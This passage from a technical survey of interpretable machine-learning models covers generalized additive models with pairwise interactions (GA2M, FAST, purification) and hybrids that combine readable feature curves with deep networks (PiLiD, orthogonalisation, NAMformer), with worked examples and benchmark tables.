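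Unlike an EBM, NODE-GAM can also be pretrained when few rows have labels. It first learns from the unlabelled rows by predicting some features from others, and Chang and colleagues found that this improved its accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues also used a NAM inside a larger medical model. For more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients, the NAM turned each patient's measurements into the settings of a second model, which predicted the risk of death with and without a treatment. The curves suggested that anticoagulants helped less as a marker of inflammation rose, while glucocorticoids helped slightly more. The data came from ordinary care rather than a randomised trial, so the curves could mislead in the same way as the asthma curve in the pneumonia model. An EBM could not have replaced the NAM, because patient records don't contain the settings it had to produce. The NAM could only be trained by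 passing the second model's error back through that model to the curves.

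## Adding interactions between features

The methods in the previous section all fit one curve per feature, so none can represent an interaction. The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR), where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1. In any additive model, the scores for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because each total contains the constant twice and each curve's values at 0 and 1 once. For XOR, the first two outcomes add up to 0 and the other two to 2, so no choice of curves can match all four. The table compares XOR with AND, where the outcome is 1 only if both features are 1, assuming the four inputs are equally common.

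| Inputs | XOR | Best additive fit | AND | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.25 | | 0.0625 |
| R-squared | | 0 | | 0.67 |

For XOR, both curves are flat and the model does no better than always predicting the average, however much data it has. The same is true for the product $x_1x_2$ of two independent features spread evenly from −1 to 1. The product averages zero at any fixed $x_1$, so the best curves are flat and the mean squared error equals the product's full variance, 1/9. AND, where the curves capture only part of the effect, is probably more typical of real data.

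The effect of the hour on bike rentals depends on whether it is a working day. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they have one broad peak around midday. A model with a single curve for the hour has to average the two patterns. *BAM* reports that adding interactions to an EBM lowers its root mean squared error on this dataset from 99.8 to 49.4.

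Some interactions disappear when the outcome is put on a different scale. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that a product of two positive features becomes a sum after taking logarithms, since $\log(x_1x_2) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$. If effects on a positive outcome plausibly multiply, a log scale is worth trying before adding any pairwise interactions.

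### GA2M and the number of pairs

Adding selected pairs to the additive model gives a GA2M, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected pairs. A reader can view each $f_{ij}$ as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. With $D$ features there are $D(D-1)/2$ possible pairs, which soon becomes too many to read as $D$ grows. The last column below assumes one minute per plot, though a heatmap probably takes longer.

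| Features | Possible pairs | Curves plus heatmaps | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 55 | about 1 hour |
| 30 | 435 | 465 | about 8 hours |
| 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | about 84 hours |

The total understates the work, because one feature's effect is spread over its own curve and up to $D-1$ heatmaps. A model with every possible pair can also overfit. *LIT-LVM* (2025) notes that the pairs often outnumber the rows of data, and that penalties designed to remove unneeded terms may not prevent overfitting.

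### Choosing pairs with FAST

Ideally, the software would fit a surface for every remaining pair, add the best one, refit the whole model and start again. That takes too long on large datasets, so Lou and colleagues use a shorter procedure:

1. Fit the single-feature curves until they stop improving, then freeze them.
2. Compute the residuals, which now contain whatever the curves could not express.
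3. Score every pair on the residuals with a quick test called FAST, and rank the pairs.
4. Keep the top $K$ pairs and fit their surfaces to the residuals by boosting. The available computing power sets $K$.

FAST cuts the range of each of the two features once, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. If quadrant $q$ holds $n_q$ cases with average residual $\bar r_q$, the prediction reduces the total squared error by

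$$\sum_{q=1}^{4} n_q\, \bar r_q^{\,2}$$

In 400 cases of XOR, with 100 in each quadrant, the frozen curves leave an average residual of +0.5 or −0.5 in each quadrant, so the reduction is 400 × 0.25 = 100, which is all of the squared error. Two unrelated features might show averages of ±0.05 by chance, for a reduction of 1. The test is fast because the software builds one table of running totals for each pair of features and uses it to find the sums for any cuts without going back to the data.

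Once the curves have converged, no single cut on one feature reduces the error any further. An ordinary tree is built one cut at a time, so its first cut would be random. To fit the surfaces, Lou and colleagues therefore search for three cuts together, one on the first feature and then one on the second feature on each side of that cut.

They tested the result on ten datasets. On the ones with many features, they also tried adding the same number of pairs at random.

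| Dataset | No pairs | 1,000 random pairs | 1,000 FAST pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications (RMSE) | 21.62 | 11.37 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| Physics (% wrong) | 28.83 | 28.82 | 28.20 | 28.48 |
| Gisette, 5,000 features (% wrong) | 3.95 | 3.53 | 2.91 | 3.25 |

Adding pairs closed the gap to the random forest on all three datasets. On the telecommunications data, random pairs did nearly as well as FAST, but that dataset has fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, so a random thousand includes most of the useful ones. The method of choosing pairs matters when the model can keep only a small share of the candidates. These accuracies came from models with a thousand heatmaps each, too many for anyone to read, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a readable GA2M would be.

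#### How far to trust the ranking

FAST needs a lot of data to rank pairs well. On an artificial function with 11 true pairs and 10,000 rows, it ranked ten of them first, followed by one false pair and then the eleventh. It took about 10 seconds, including fitting the curves, while the most accurate competing method took almost a week. But with 100 features, FAST needed about a million rows to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. It did poorly whenever there were fewer rows than pairs.

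Correlated features also produce false pairs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact and $x_6$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$, then $x_2$ and $x_6$ appear to interact too. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95. The false pair got into the model, but its weight (the standard deviation of its contribution) shrank quickly as boosting went on, because the true pair explained the same residuals. If the shortlist had left out the true pair, the false one would presumably have kept its weight.

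In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead get candidate interactions from TabPFN, a black-box foundation model for tabular data. For each row, they measure how TabPFN's prediction changes when they mask features together rather than separately. They then add the combinations that appear in the most rows to an EBM. They ranked nine selection methods, with 1 the best, on 79 datasets, allowing between one and eight interactions. Their method had an average rank of 3.5 on regression error, against 4.6 for FAST, and 3.1 against 3.8 on classification. Ranks don't show how big the improvements were, and the datasets all had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. The choice of method mattered less as the number of interactions grew, which fits the random-pairs result above.

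In the same experiments, the selected pairs changed when the methods used 400 samples instead of 500, which is a reason for caution in interpreting them. FAST kept only 60% of its eight pairs, and the new method kept 75%.

The heredity rule, which *LIT-LVM* describes, shortens the list with much less computation. It first selects the features with strong main effects, then considers only pairs among them. However, it would discard an XOR interaction, where neither feature has any main effect.

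### When a pair term absorbs main effects

A GA2M has a freedom that a plain additive model lacks. For any function $h$ of the first feature,

$$f_1(x_1) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = \big[f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)\big] + \big[f_{12}(x_1,x_2) - h(x_1)\big]$$

The right-hand side is another valid GA2M, because $f_{12} - h$ is still a function of the same pair. It makes the same predictions, but its curve for the first feature can have any shape. We can't use the data to choose between the two versions, so a reader needs a convention for choosing one.

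Lengerich and colleagues propose that a pair term should contain only what the single-feature curves cannot represent. Their procedure, called purification, subtracts each row's average from that row of the pair's table and adds it to the row feature's curve. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. It then moves each curve's average into the constant.

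Suppose a loan model has flat curves for missed payments and high debt, and a pair term that adds 4 to the log-odds of default for applicants with both. Suppose also that all four combinations of the two features are equally common.

| Pair term (missed payments, high debt) | no, no | no, yes | yes, no | yes, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After removing the row averages (0 and 2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
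| After removing the column averages (−1 and 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The curve for missed payments first has heights 0 and 2, which become −1 and +1 when their average of 1 is moved to the constant. The curve for high debt has heights −1 and +1. An applicant with both now scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and one with missed payments only scores 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, both the same as before. Before purification, someone who looked only at the curves would have concluded that neither feature mattered.

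The purified version is unique, but it isn't always easier to read. "Add 4 if both are true" is a shorter description of this model than two curves and a table of ±1. In the purified plots, missed payments appear to raise every applicant's risk by 2, and the reader has to check the pair table to see that this increase cancels out for applicants without high debt.

The result also depends on the population used for the averages. If only 20% of applicants have missed payments and, independently, 20% have high debt, the curve for missed payments rises by 0.8 instead of 2, although the model's predictions are the same. Lengerich and colleagues recommend weighting by the true distribution of the data, which the builder has to estimate. When the features are correlated, the row and column averaging has to be repeated, but they prove that each step at least halves the amount left to move.

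How much purification matters depends on the fitting method. In a boosted-tree model that gave main effects no priority, the unpurified latitude–longitude surface for California house prices put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed the error. A GA2M fits the curves first, so purification has less to move from the pair surfaces into the curves. On intensive-care data, it hardly changed the GA2M's curve for age but clearly changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure that appeared in many pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative that builds a similar zero-average constraint into training. Neither approach determines how correlated features share an effect.

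### Alternatives to heatmaps

A GA2M spreads each feature's effect over several plots, whether or not it has been purified. Three designs published in 2026 are meant to reduce that burden in different ways.

#### Curves that switch with a condition

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a feature several curves and uses simple conditions on other features to choose between them. In its bike-rental model, the hour has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 am, the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Every prediction is still the sum of one contribution per feature.

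Training starts with a black box, by default XGBoost. For each feature that seems to interact, the software measures how the black box's response to that feature varies from case to case. It then grows a small decision tree on the other features to divide the cases into groups with similar responses, each with its own curve for the feature. It keeps the tree only if the extra curves explain at least one more percentage point of the variance in the black box's predictions. Finally, it fits all the curves to the real data by boosting, updating each curve with only the cases in its group. With the default tree depth of two, a feature has at most four curves and the conditions that define a group can involve two other features, so the model can express some three-way interactions that no GA2M can.

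Three artificial datasets of 1,000 rows show where this helps. The figures are R-squared.

| What the effect of one feature depends on | No pairs | GA2M | Switching curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of a second feature | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| The signs of two other features | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| The exact value of a second feature | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

Results on real data were less favourable. On 24 datasets, the model never did worse than an EBM without pairs and did clearly better on 11. Compared with an EBM with pairs, it did better on one dataset, tied on 12 and did worse on 11. It did have fewer plots to read, with an average of about eight extra curves compared with about 15 heatmaps for the EBM. Twenty-five study participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using the curves and 34% using a GA2M's plots, though the study did not counterbalance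 the order of the two conditions.

A feature's curve can miss part of its effect on the prediction, because changing the feature can also change which curves apply to other features. The paper marks the points where this happens with dotted lines on the plots. In the bike model, the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, with one set of conditions up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving from 6 am to 7 am therefore changes other features' contributions, and the prediction rises by between 36 and 334 rentals more than the hour's curve indicates. A feature that appears in many conditions has many such lines, which make its plot hard to use.

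#### A dial between additive and flexible

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, give each feature several small networks, called experts, that take only that feature as input. A gate takes all the features as input and sets the weight of each expert. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. The plot for a feature is therefore a band, and the other features determine where in the band a case falls.

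A penalty $\lambda$ on the disagreement among a feature's experts controls the width of the band. When $\lambda$ is very large, the experts agree, the gate no longer matters, and the model is additive. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variance in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over the features. For California house prices they report:

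| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| RMSE | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.458 | 0.515 | 0.582 |

On the same data, a neural additive model had an RMSE of 0.572, compared with 0.476 for the best GA2M and 0.443 for XGBoost. Across six datasets with $\lambda = 0.1$, the model came close to the best GA2M or beat it. It beat the plain additive models clearly on house prices and song release years and slightly on two hospital datasets, but did not beat them on income or credit data.

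Xiong and colleagues count this as one plot per feature, whereas the number of plots for a GA2M can grow with the square of the number of features. The count is right, but their plots show less. At the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.1, about 44% of the variation in a typical feature's contribution comes from the other features, and the band doesn't show how. They can plot the gate's response to one pair at a time, but that means using heatmaps again. Most of the accuracy comes from low values of $\lambda$, where the plots explain least. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 makes the bands informative, but the error is then higher than that of all four GA2Ms they tested.

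#### One bump per pair

*BAM* proposes a bivariate additive model, which keeps the feature pairs but restricts each pair's surface to a single smooth hill or valley. It argues that the heatmaps from EBM and NODE-GAM have such irregular contours and sharp local changes that an expert can't check them against what is known about the subject. Each surface in the bivariate additive model is a two-dimensional bell curve, described completely by eight numbers (a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths). The model has no separate curves for single features, but a component can choose the same feature twice, which makes it a curve for that feature alone.

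The model learns which two features to use in each component through the same gradual sharpening as NODE-GAM. The outcome depends on the random start, so the method trains ten times and keeps the run with the lowest training error.

A three-component model of survival on the Titanic is easy to follow. The first component raises the score of women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the constant and the three components are −0.010, +0.005, −2.012 and +0.097. They add up to about −1.92, which gives a 13% chance of survival. The second component accounts for almost all of this score.

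The benchmark models had 15 components. On bike rentals, the error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the EBM without pairs and 49.4 for the EBM with them. On California house prices, it was 0.589, compared with 0.550 and 0.462 respectively. The model did worse than the EBM without pairs on four of the six datasets, so the simple shape reduces accuracy where interactions are weak and the single-feature effects are complicated. The model is best suited to problems where a few strong pairs drive the outcome and somebody has to approve each one. Two bumps can also overlap, and the paper doesn't settle how to decide which of them an effect should be attributed to.

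### When to stop adding terms

Before adding pairs, it makes sense to compare the model without them to a black box such as XGBoost on held-out data. If the two perform equally well, pairs add plots for no benefit. In the 24 datasets used to test the switching curves, XGBoost beat the additive model on 12 of the 14 regression problems but on only 5 of the 10 classification problems.

If there is a gap, one can add pairs in ranked order, plot the held-out error against their number, and stop when the next few pairs improve it by less than it varies between test folds. Waiting for the error to rise is a poor rule. Lou and colleagues found their models fairly robust to surplus pairs, so the error may stay flat while the number of heatmaps grows. Returns usually diminish early. With the switching curves, trees of depth one, two and three closed 17%, 37% and 49% of the gap to XGBoost on the median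 regression dataset, while the number of interactions roughly doubled with each added level.

A significance test sets a stricter standard, which suits cases where the pair itself is a finding, for example in medicine. Huang, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling*, explain that ordinary p-values are too small when the same data were used to choose the main effects, so the test accepts spurious pairs. Testing on a separate part of the data avoids this but wastes information. Their method adds a little random noise when it selects the main effects, then computes p-values that account for the selection. In a simulated example, its p-values were valid and its confidence intervals were shorter than those from splitting the data. The method tests only for interactions in the form of a product, so it can miss others. Even with valid p-values,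 about 250 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 features would pass a 5% threshold if none were real.

In simulations, the strict screening methods in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) kept far fewer feature pairs than an established competitor, with a smaller share of false ones, but predicted somewhat less well.

The last limit is the number of plots that someone will check. The builder can purify the model, rank all the terms by the standard deviation of their contributions, and remove the lowest-ranked pairs until there is time to check the rest. Purification has to come first because a pair that has absorbed a main effect looks more important than it is. The builder should also set the number of pairs explicitly, since the software's default can be large and may change. *BAM* gives the default for EBMs as five pairs per feature, which would mean 150 heatmaps for 30 features, but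 the current documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* lists a different setting. If the error is still too high with as many plots as people can check, the remaining option is a hybrid model, which uses a deep network for the other interactions.

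## Combining piecewise linear feature effects with a deep network

The deep network in a hybrid model learns the interactions, so the builder doesn't have to choose pairs of features or check dozens of heatmaps. But the network can also learn single-feature effects that the curves are meant to capture, and then the plots misrepresent how the model uses a feature.

### From app recommendations to PiLiD

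The design comes from recommender systems. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that ranks apps in the Google Play store. Its "wide" part is a linear model whose inputs include hand-picked combinations, such as a column that equals 1 if the user has installed Netflix and the store is showing them Pandora. This part memorises which apps go together. The "deep" part turns each category into a short list of learned numbers and passes these through three layers of ReLU units, so it can also score combinations that never occurred in the data. The model adds the log-odds from the two parts.

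Cheng and colleagues train the wide and deep parts jointly. In an ensemble, each model trains separately and only the predictions are combined, so each model has to predict well alone. Joint training uses the error of the combined prediction to adjust both parts at once, and the wide part only has to make up for the weaknesses of the deep part. The wide part can therefore be small, but its weights may describe a correction to the deep part instead of a feature's full effect.

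In a three-week live test, the hybrid raised app installations by 3.9% compared with a wide-only model, while a deep-only model raised them by 2.9%. On stored data, the three performed almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.728 for the hybrid, 0.726 for the wide model and 0.722 for the deep one. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2018) later fed the same raw features to both parts in *DeepFM*, so nobody had to design feature combinations by hand.

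Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, adapted the design for readability. Their model, PiLiD (for "piecewise linear and deep"), replaces the wide part with one piecewise linear curve per feature:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{D} f_j(x_j) + d(x_1, \dots, x_D)$$

The $f_j$ are the curves, and $d$ is a multilayer network that receives all the features.

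### How PiLiD draws and trains its curves

PiLiD divides the range of each numerical feature, from the smallest value in the data to the largest, into equal intervals. It then replaces the feature with one number per interval. The number is 1 if the value lies above the interval, 0 if it lies below, and the fraction of the interval below the value if it lies inside. On a scale from 0 to 100 with five intervals, 50 becomes (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0).

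Each interval has one learned weight, called its increment, which is how much the curve rises or falls across that interval. The height of the curve is the sum of the encoding's values, each multiplied by the increment for its interval. The increments below are invented.

| Interval | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increment | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | |
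| Encoding of 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Encoding of 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.25 | 0.55 |

The curve rises from 0 to 0.9 at a feature value of 60, then falls to 0.3 at 100. It is straight within each interval, so between 40 and 60 each unit of the feature raises the curve by 0.2/20 = 0.01.

With one interval, the curve is a straight line, and with very many it overfits. Guo and colleagues suggest 5, 10 or 15 intervals. Intervals of equal width work badly when a feature has outliers. If one applicant earns 10 million and everyone else earns less than 200,000, five intervals are each about 2 million wide, and the curve is a straight line for everyone but that applicant. Cutting off extreme values or taking logarithms first avoids this.

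Because the encoding is fixed before training, ordinary linear regression can fit the increments. PiLiD first regresses the outcome on the encoded columns, without the network, and uses the coefficients as the initial increments. The network starts from random weights. Training then adjusts both parts in small batches, using the error of their sum, as in the Google Play model. It does not constrain the curves to stay near their initial least-squares fit.

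### The 2020 experiments

Guo and colleagues first tested PiLiD on simulated data, where they knew the true curves. Each curve was a random polynomial of degree ten, and the outcome was the sum of the curves plus some interactions. They ran 20 trials per setting. The table gives the mean squared error and its spread for simulations with 20,000 cases.

| Model | 10 features | 30 features | 50 features |
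|---|---|---|---|
| PiLiD, 20 intervals | 0.266 ± 0.006 | 0.279 ± 0.006 | 0.345 ± 0.014 |
| PiLiD, 1 interval | 0.268 ± 0.007 | 0.277 ± 0.006 | 0.352 ± 0.012 |
| Plain network | 0.271 ± 0.013 | 0.282 ± 0.004 | 0.368 ± 0.024 |
| Additive model | 0.298 ± 0.004 | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.373 ± 0.007 |
| Linear regression | 0.352 ± 0.005 | 0.287 ± 0.006 | 0.418 ± 0.010 |

PiLiD had a lower average error than the plain network throughout, but the differences were within the spread of the errors. With only 5,000 cases, a random forest or a support vector machine did better than PiLiD in four of the five settings.

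In the second row, a PiLiD model with a single straight line per feature predicted about as well as one with 20 segments, although the true curves were polynomials of degree ten. The model's deep network must have learned the bends that the straight lines lacked. So a PiLiD model can predict well even when its plots have the wrong shape.

The comparison on real data covered hourly bike rentals, a bank's marketing calls, spam detection and the skill of video game players. The bike column gives mean squared error, and the others give AUC.

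| Model | Bike sharing | Bank marketing | Spam | Player skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiLiD | 0.068 ± 0.009 | 0.938 ± 0.003 | 0.978 ± 0.002 | 0.877 ± 0.006 |
| Plain network | 0.071 ± 0.009 | 0.929 ± 0.003 | 0.966 ± 0.003 | 0.864 ± 0.005 |
| GA2M | 0.101 ± 0.002 | 0.902 ± 0.006 | 0.959 ± 0.001 | 0.856 ± 0.004 |
| Additive model | 0.215 ± 0.002 | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.923 ± 0.001 | 0.811 ± 0.002 |
| PiLiB | 0.107 ± 0.011 | 0.924 ± 0.003 | 0.965 ± 0.005 | 0.862 ± 0.005 |

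On bike sharing, PiLiD and the plain network tied, since the gap of 0.003 is a third of the spread. The three AUC gaps, 0.009 to 0.013, are at least twice the spread, so the curves seem to have helped the network on those three datasets. The gaps between PiLiD and the additive model are far larger than the spread on all four datasets. The comparison left out boosted trees, the usual black box for tabular data, so it did not show that PiLiD matched the best models of 2020.

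#### Restricting the network to small interactions

PiLiB, the variant in the last row, makes the deep part readable too. It splits the network into 20 small blocks that can each use at most three features. A penalty also pushes the blocks towards two features each, so that a reader can draw their outputs as heatmaps. The software first learns which features each block needs, then fixes that choice and continues to train the remaining weights. One heatmap for the spam data suggests that long runs of capital letters make spam more likely when the word "receive" is rare.

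The restriction removed all of PiLiD's gain over the plain network. PiLiB's AUCs were 0.013 to 0.015 lower than PiLiD's, and its error on bike sharing was more than 50% higher. On that dataset, Guo and colleagues' own table shows an error of 0.107 for PiLiB and 0.101 for the GA2M, which contradicts their statement that both of their models outperform all the additive models. The difference is within PiLiB's spread, so the two models perform about equally there, and the GA2M is easier to read because none of its terms involves three features.

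### Same predictions, different curves

As with a pair term in a GA2M, any function $h$ of the first feature can move between the curve and the network without changing a prediction:

$$f_1(x_1) + d(x_1,\dots,x_D) = \big[f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)\big] + \big[d(x_1,\dots,x_D) - h(x_1)\big]$$

Unlike a pair term, the network can absorb part of every curve at once, and nobody can see this by looking at it.

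Suppose a loan model scores applicants on missed payments and high debt, and all four combinations are equally common. These two invented hybrids give identical scores:

| Missed payments, high debt | no, no | no, yes | yes, no | yes, yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid A: curve for missed payments | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Hybrid A: curve for high debt | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Hybrid A: network | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
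| Hybrid B: curve for missed payments | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hybrid B: curve for high debt | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Hybrid B: network | −2 | −4 | +2 | +4 |
| Total score, either hybrid | −2 | −2 | 0 | +4 |

Missed payments raise the risk in hybrid A, but the visible curve in hybrid B suggests that they lower it. This happens because hybrid B's network has learned the real effect and the curve partly cancels it. An applicant who read hybrid B's plot would wrongly conclude that missing a payment lowers their risk.

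Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PiLiD can sometimes predict as accurately from random initial increments as from their regression-based start, yet fail to describe the true feature curves. With 20,000 cases and 20 intervals, the errors were almost the same, at 0.304 for the regression-based start and 0.306 for the random start. With 10,000 cases and five intervals, the random start did better, at 0.331 against 0.341. In other settings it did worse. In plots from 20 trials with 15,000 cases and 20 features, the regression-based start gave curves close to the true ones, and the random start did not.

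Their evidence for stability is weaker than it looks. For the video game players, the curve for age rose and then fell, and its shape stayed similar when they changed the number of intervals. They attribute this similarity partly to the starting point. All these runs began from a least-squares fit to the same data, so the similar curves don't show that joint training would produce that shape from a different starting point. Retraining from several different starting points and comparing the plots would be a better check.

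More data helps only if the two parts receive different inputs. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, study networks that read an image while separate terms handle features such as age. They prove that the mean squared error in either part's effect is at most the model's prediction error, excluding noise, multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

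Here $\rho$ is the highest possible correlation between a function of one part's inputs and a function of the other's. The multiplier is about 5 at $\rho = 0.9$ and about 50 at $\rho = 0.99$. In PiLiD, the network receives every feature that has a curve, so $\rho$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even for a model that predicts perfectly.

### Orthogonalising the network

The best-developed remedy assigns to the interpretable part of the model every effect that part can express. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2020) combines splines and linear terms with a deep network, an approach known as semi-structured regression. At each training step, the method regresses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer on the columns of the interpretable part's design matrix and keeps only the residuals, so the network cannot contribute anything that a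 weighted sum of those columns could produce.

A test of the method used simulated data with ten features and 1,500 cases. The true score contained a linear and a nonlinear effect for each feature, plus the product of all ten, and the network received all ten features. The fitted curves followed the true ones except when the noise was at least 25 times as strong as the signal. The software package *deepregression* (2021) implements the method. *Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (2026) uses the package and explains that builders often give the interpretable part and the network the same features so that the interpretable part captures the main effects and the network picks up interactions that nobody had to specify in advance.

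#### Doing it after training

Orthogonalising at every step can disable the network. Training usually processes a small batch of cases at a time, for example 32. If 20 features have five intervals each, the readable part has 100 columns, and a regression with 100 columns can fit any 32 values perfectly. No residual remains, so the network contributes nothing. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, identifies this problem and moves the correction to the end:

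1. Train the hybrid without any constraint.
2. Compute the network's output $\mathbf{d}$ for every training case.
3. Regress $\mathbf{d}$ on the readable part's columns $X$, which gives coefficients $\alpha = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{d}$.
4. Add $\alpha$ to the readable part's weights $\beta$ and subtract $X\alpha$ from the network's output.

The predictions do not change, because

$$X\beta + \mathbf{d} = X(\beta + \alpha) + (\mathbf{d} - X\alpha)$$

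For hybrid B, the regression gives an average network output of +3 for applicants with missed payments and −3 for the others, and no effect of high debt alone. Moving this effect to the curve for missed payments changes the curve from −1 to +2 for applicants with missed payments and from +1 to −2 for the others. The network's remaining outputs are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which gives hybrid A.

Rügamer compared the two versions with a plain network and an additive model on six small benchmark datasets. The table gives the mean squared error on three of these datasets, with the better of two network sizes for each method.

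| Dataset | Additive model | Plain network | Orthogonalised during training | Orthogonalised afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 119 | 22 | 113 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 58 | 120 | 57 |
| Concrete strength | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

On two of the others, all the methods performed about equally well. Where the network helped, orthogonalising during training removed most or all of its benefit.

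Rügamer also applied the correction to a model of US flight delays, using a database of about 120 million flights. Most of the curves hardly changed, but those for scheduled departure and arrival times became clearly larger, because the network had been modeling part of those effects. Without the correction, a reader would have underestimated how much the time of day matters.

PiLiD's encoded columns are fixed in advance, so the same regression works on a finished PiLiD model, with $\alpha$ added to the increments. For splines with a roughness penalty, the plain regression moves too much into the curves and can make them wiggly, because it leaves out the penalty. Rügamer therefore adds the penalty, which changes the formula to $(X^\top X + \lambda K)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{d}$, where the matrix $K$ measures roughness.

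#### What the corrected curve describes

Orthogonalising determines which curve to report, but only by convention. Pfeuffer and colleagues point out that it also changes the meaning of the effects when the parts of the model have different inputs. Suppose a model predicts a disease from age and a brain scan. The network extracts a measurement $s$ from the scan. On average, $s$ rises by one unit per year of age, and the true score is $\text{age} + 2s$. For two people with identical scans, each year of age adds 1 to the score. After orthogonalisation, the slope for age is 3, because the age term now includes the part of $2s$ that age predicts.

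Both numbers are correct. A slope of 3 describes how risk differs between people of different ages, including differences that arise through changes in the brain. A slope of 1 describes the effect of age when the scan stays the same. Anyone who publishes such a curve should state which of these two effects it shows.

When both parts receive the same features, changing a feature also changes the network's input, so the orthogonalised version is the natural one to report. Like purification, though, it depends on the population and doesn't determine how to divide an effect among correlated features.

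### Fitting in stages

Training the parts in sequence also limits how much the network can take over. When the parts take different inputs, such as scans for the network, Pfeuffer and colleagues first train the network alone, then freeze all but its last layer. They refit that layer together with terms for age and similar features, using a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients to stabilise them.

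The refit must use cases the network has not seen, so the method trains the network on one part of the data and refits on another. Otherwise, a large network can memorise the outcomes of its training cases, including the part due to age, leaving little for the age term to explain. On real brain scans with a deliberately introduced bias, the method predicted nearly as well as a model trained on unbiased data.

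For tabular data, the opposite order is simpler. The builder fits the curves first, freezes them and trains the network on the residuals, as Lou and colleagues do with pair terms. After a least-squares fit, the residuals are uncorrelated with every encoded column, so the network has no main effect of that form left to learn. PiLiD also fits the curves first but doesn't freeze them. Freezing them may reduce accuracy somewhat, and it doesn't stop the network from fitting noise that looks like a main effect. The regression after training can remove that false effect.

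### Keeping the network small

A penalty on the size of the network's output favours curves that accurately show each feature's effect. In the loan example, the variance of the network's output is 1 in hybrid A and 10 in hybrid B. Both fit the data equally well, so any penalty on that variance selects A. However, the penalty also shrinks real interactions, so a strong penalty reduces accuracy.

Some researchers restrict the network's design instead. *A case study of hybrid statistical models for analyzing spatio-temporal effects* (2026) models land use in a German county from historical maps and uses shallow networks with few hidden units, so that they complement the splines without dominating them. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) gives each main effect its own small network and restricts one joint network to a selected set of features. The joint network can still absorb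 the effects of those features, since even a tiny network can learn a straight line, but it cannot absorb the effect of any feature outside the set.

### NAMformer: dropping parts at random

Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, build a hybrid around a transformer for tabular data. Their model, NAMformer, works as follows:

1. It encodes each numerical feature in bins. One version uses the same ramp from 0 to 1 as PiLiD, but a decision tree chooses the boundaries, which avoids the problem with outliers.
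2. It turns each encoded feature into an embedding, a list of learned numbers that depends on that feature alone.
3. A transformer mixes the embeddings of all the features and produces one score.
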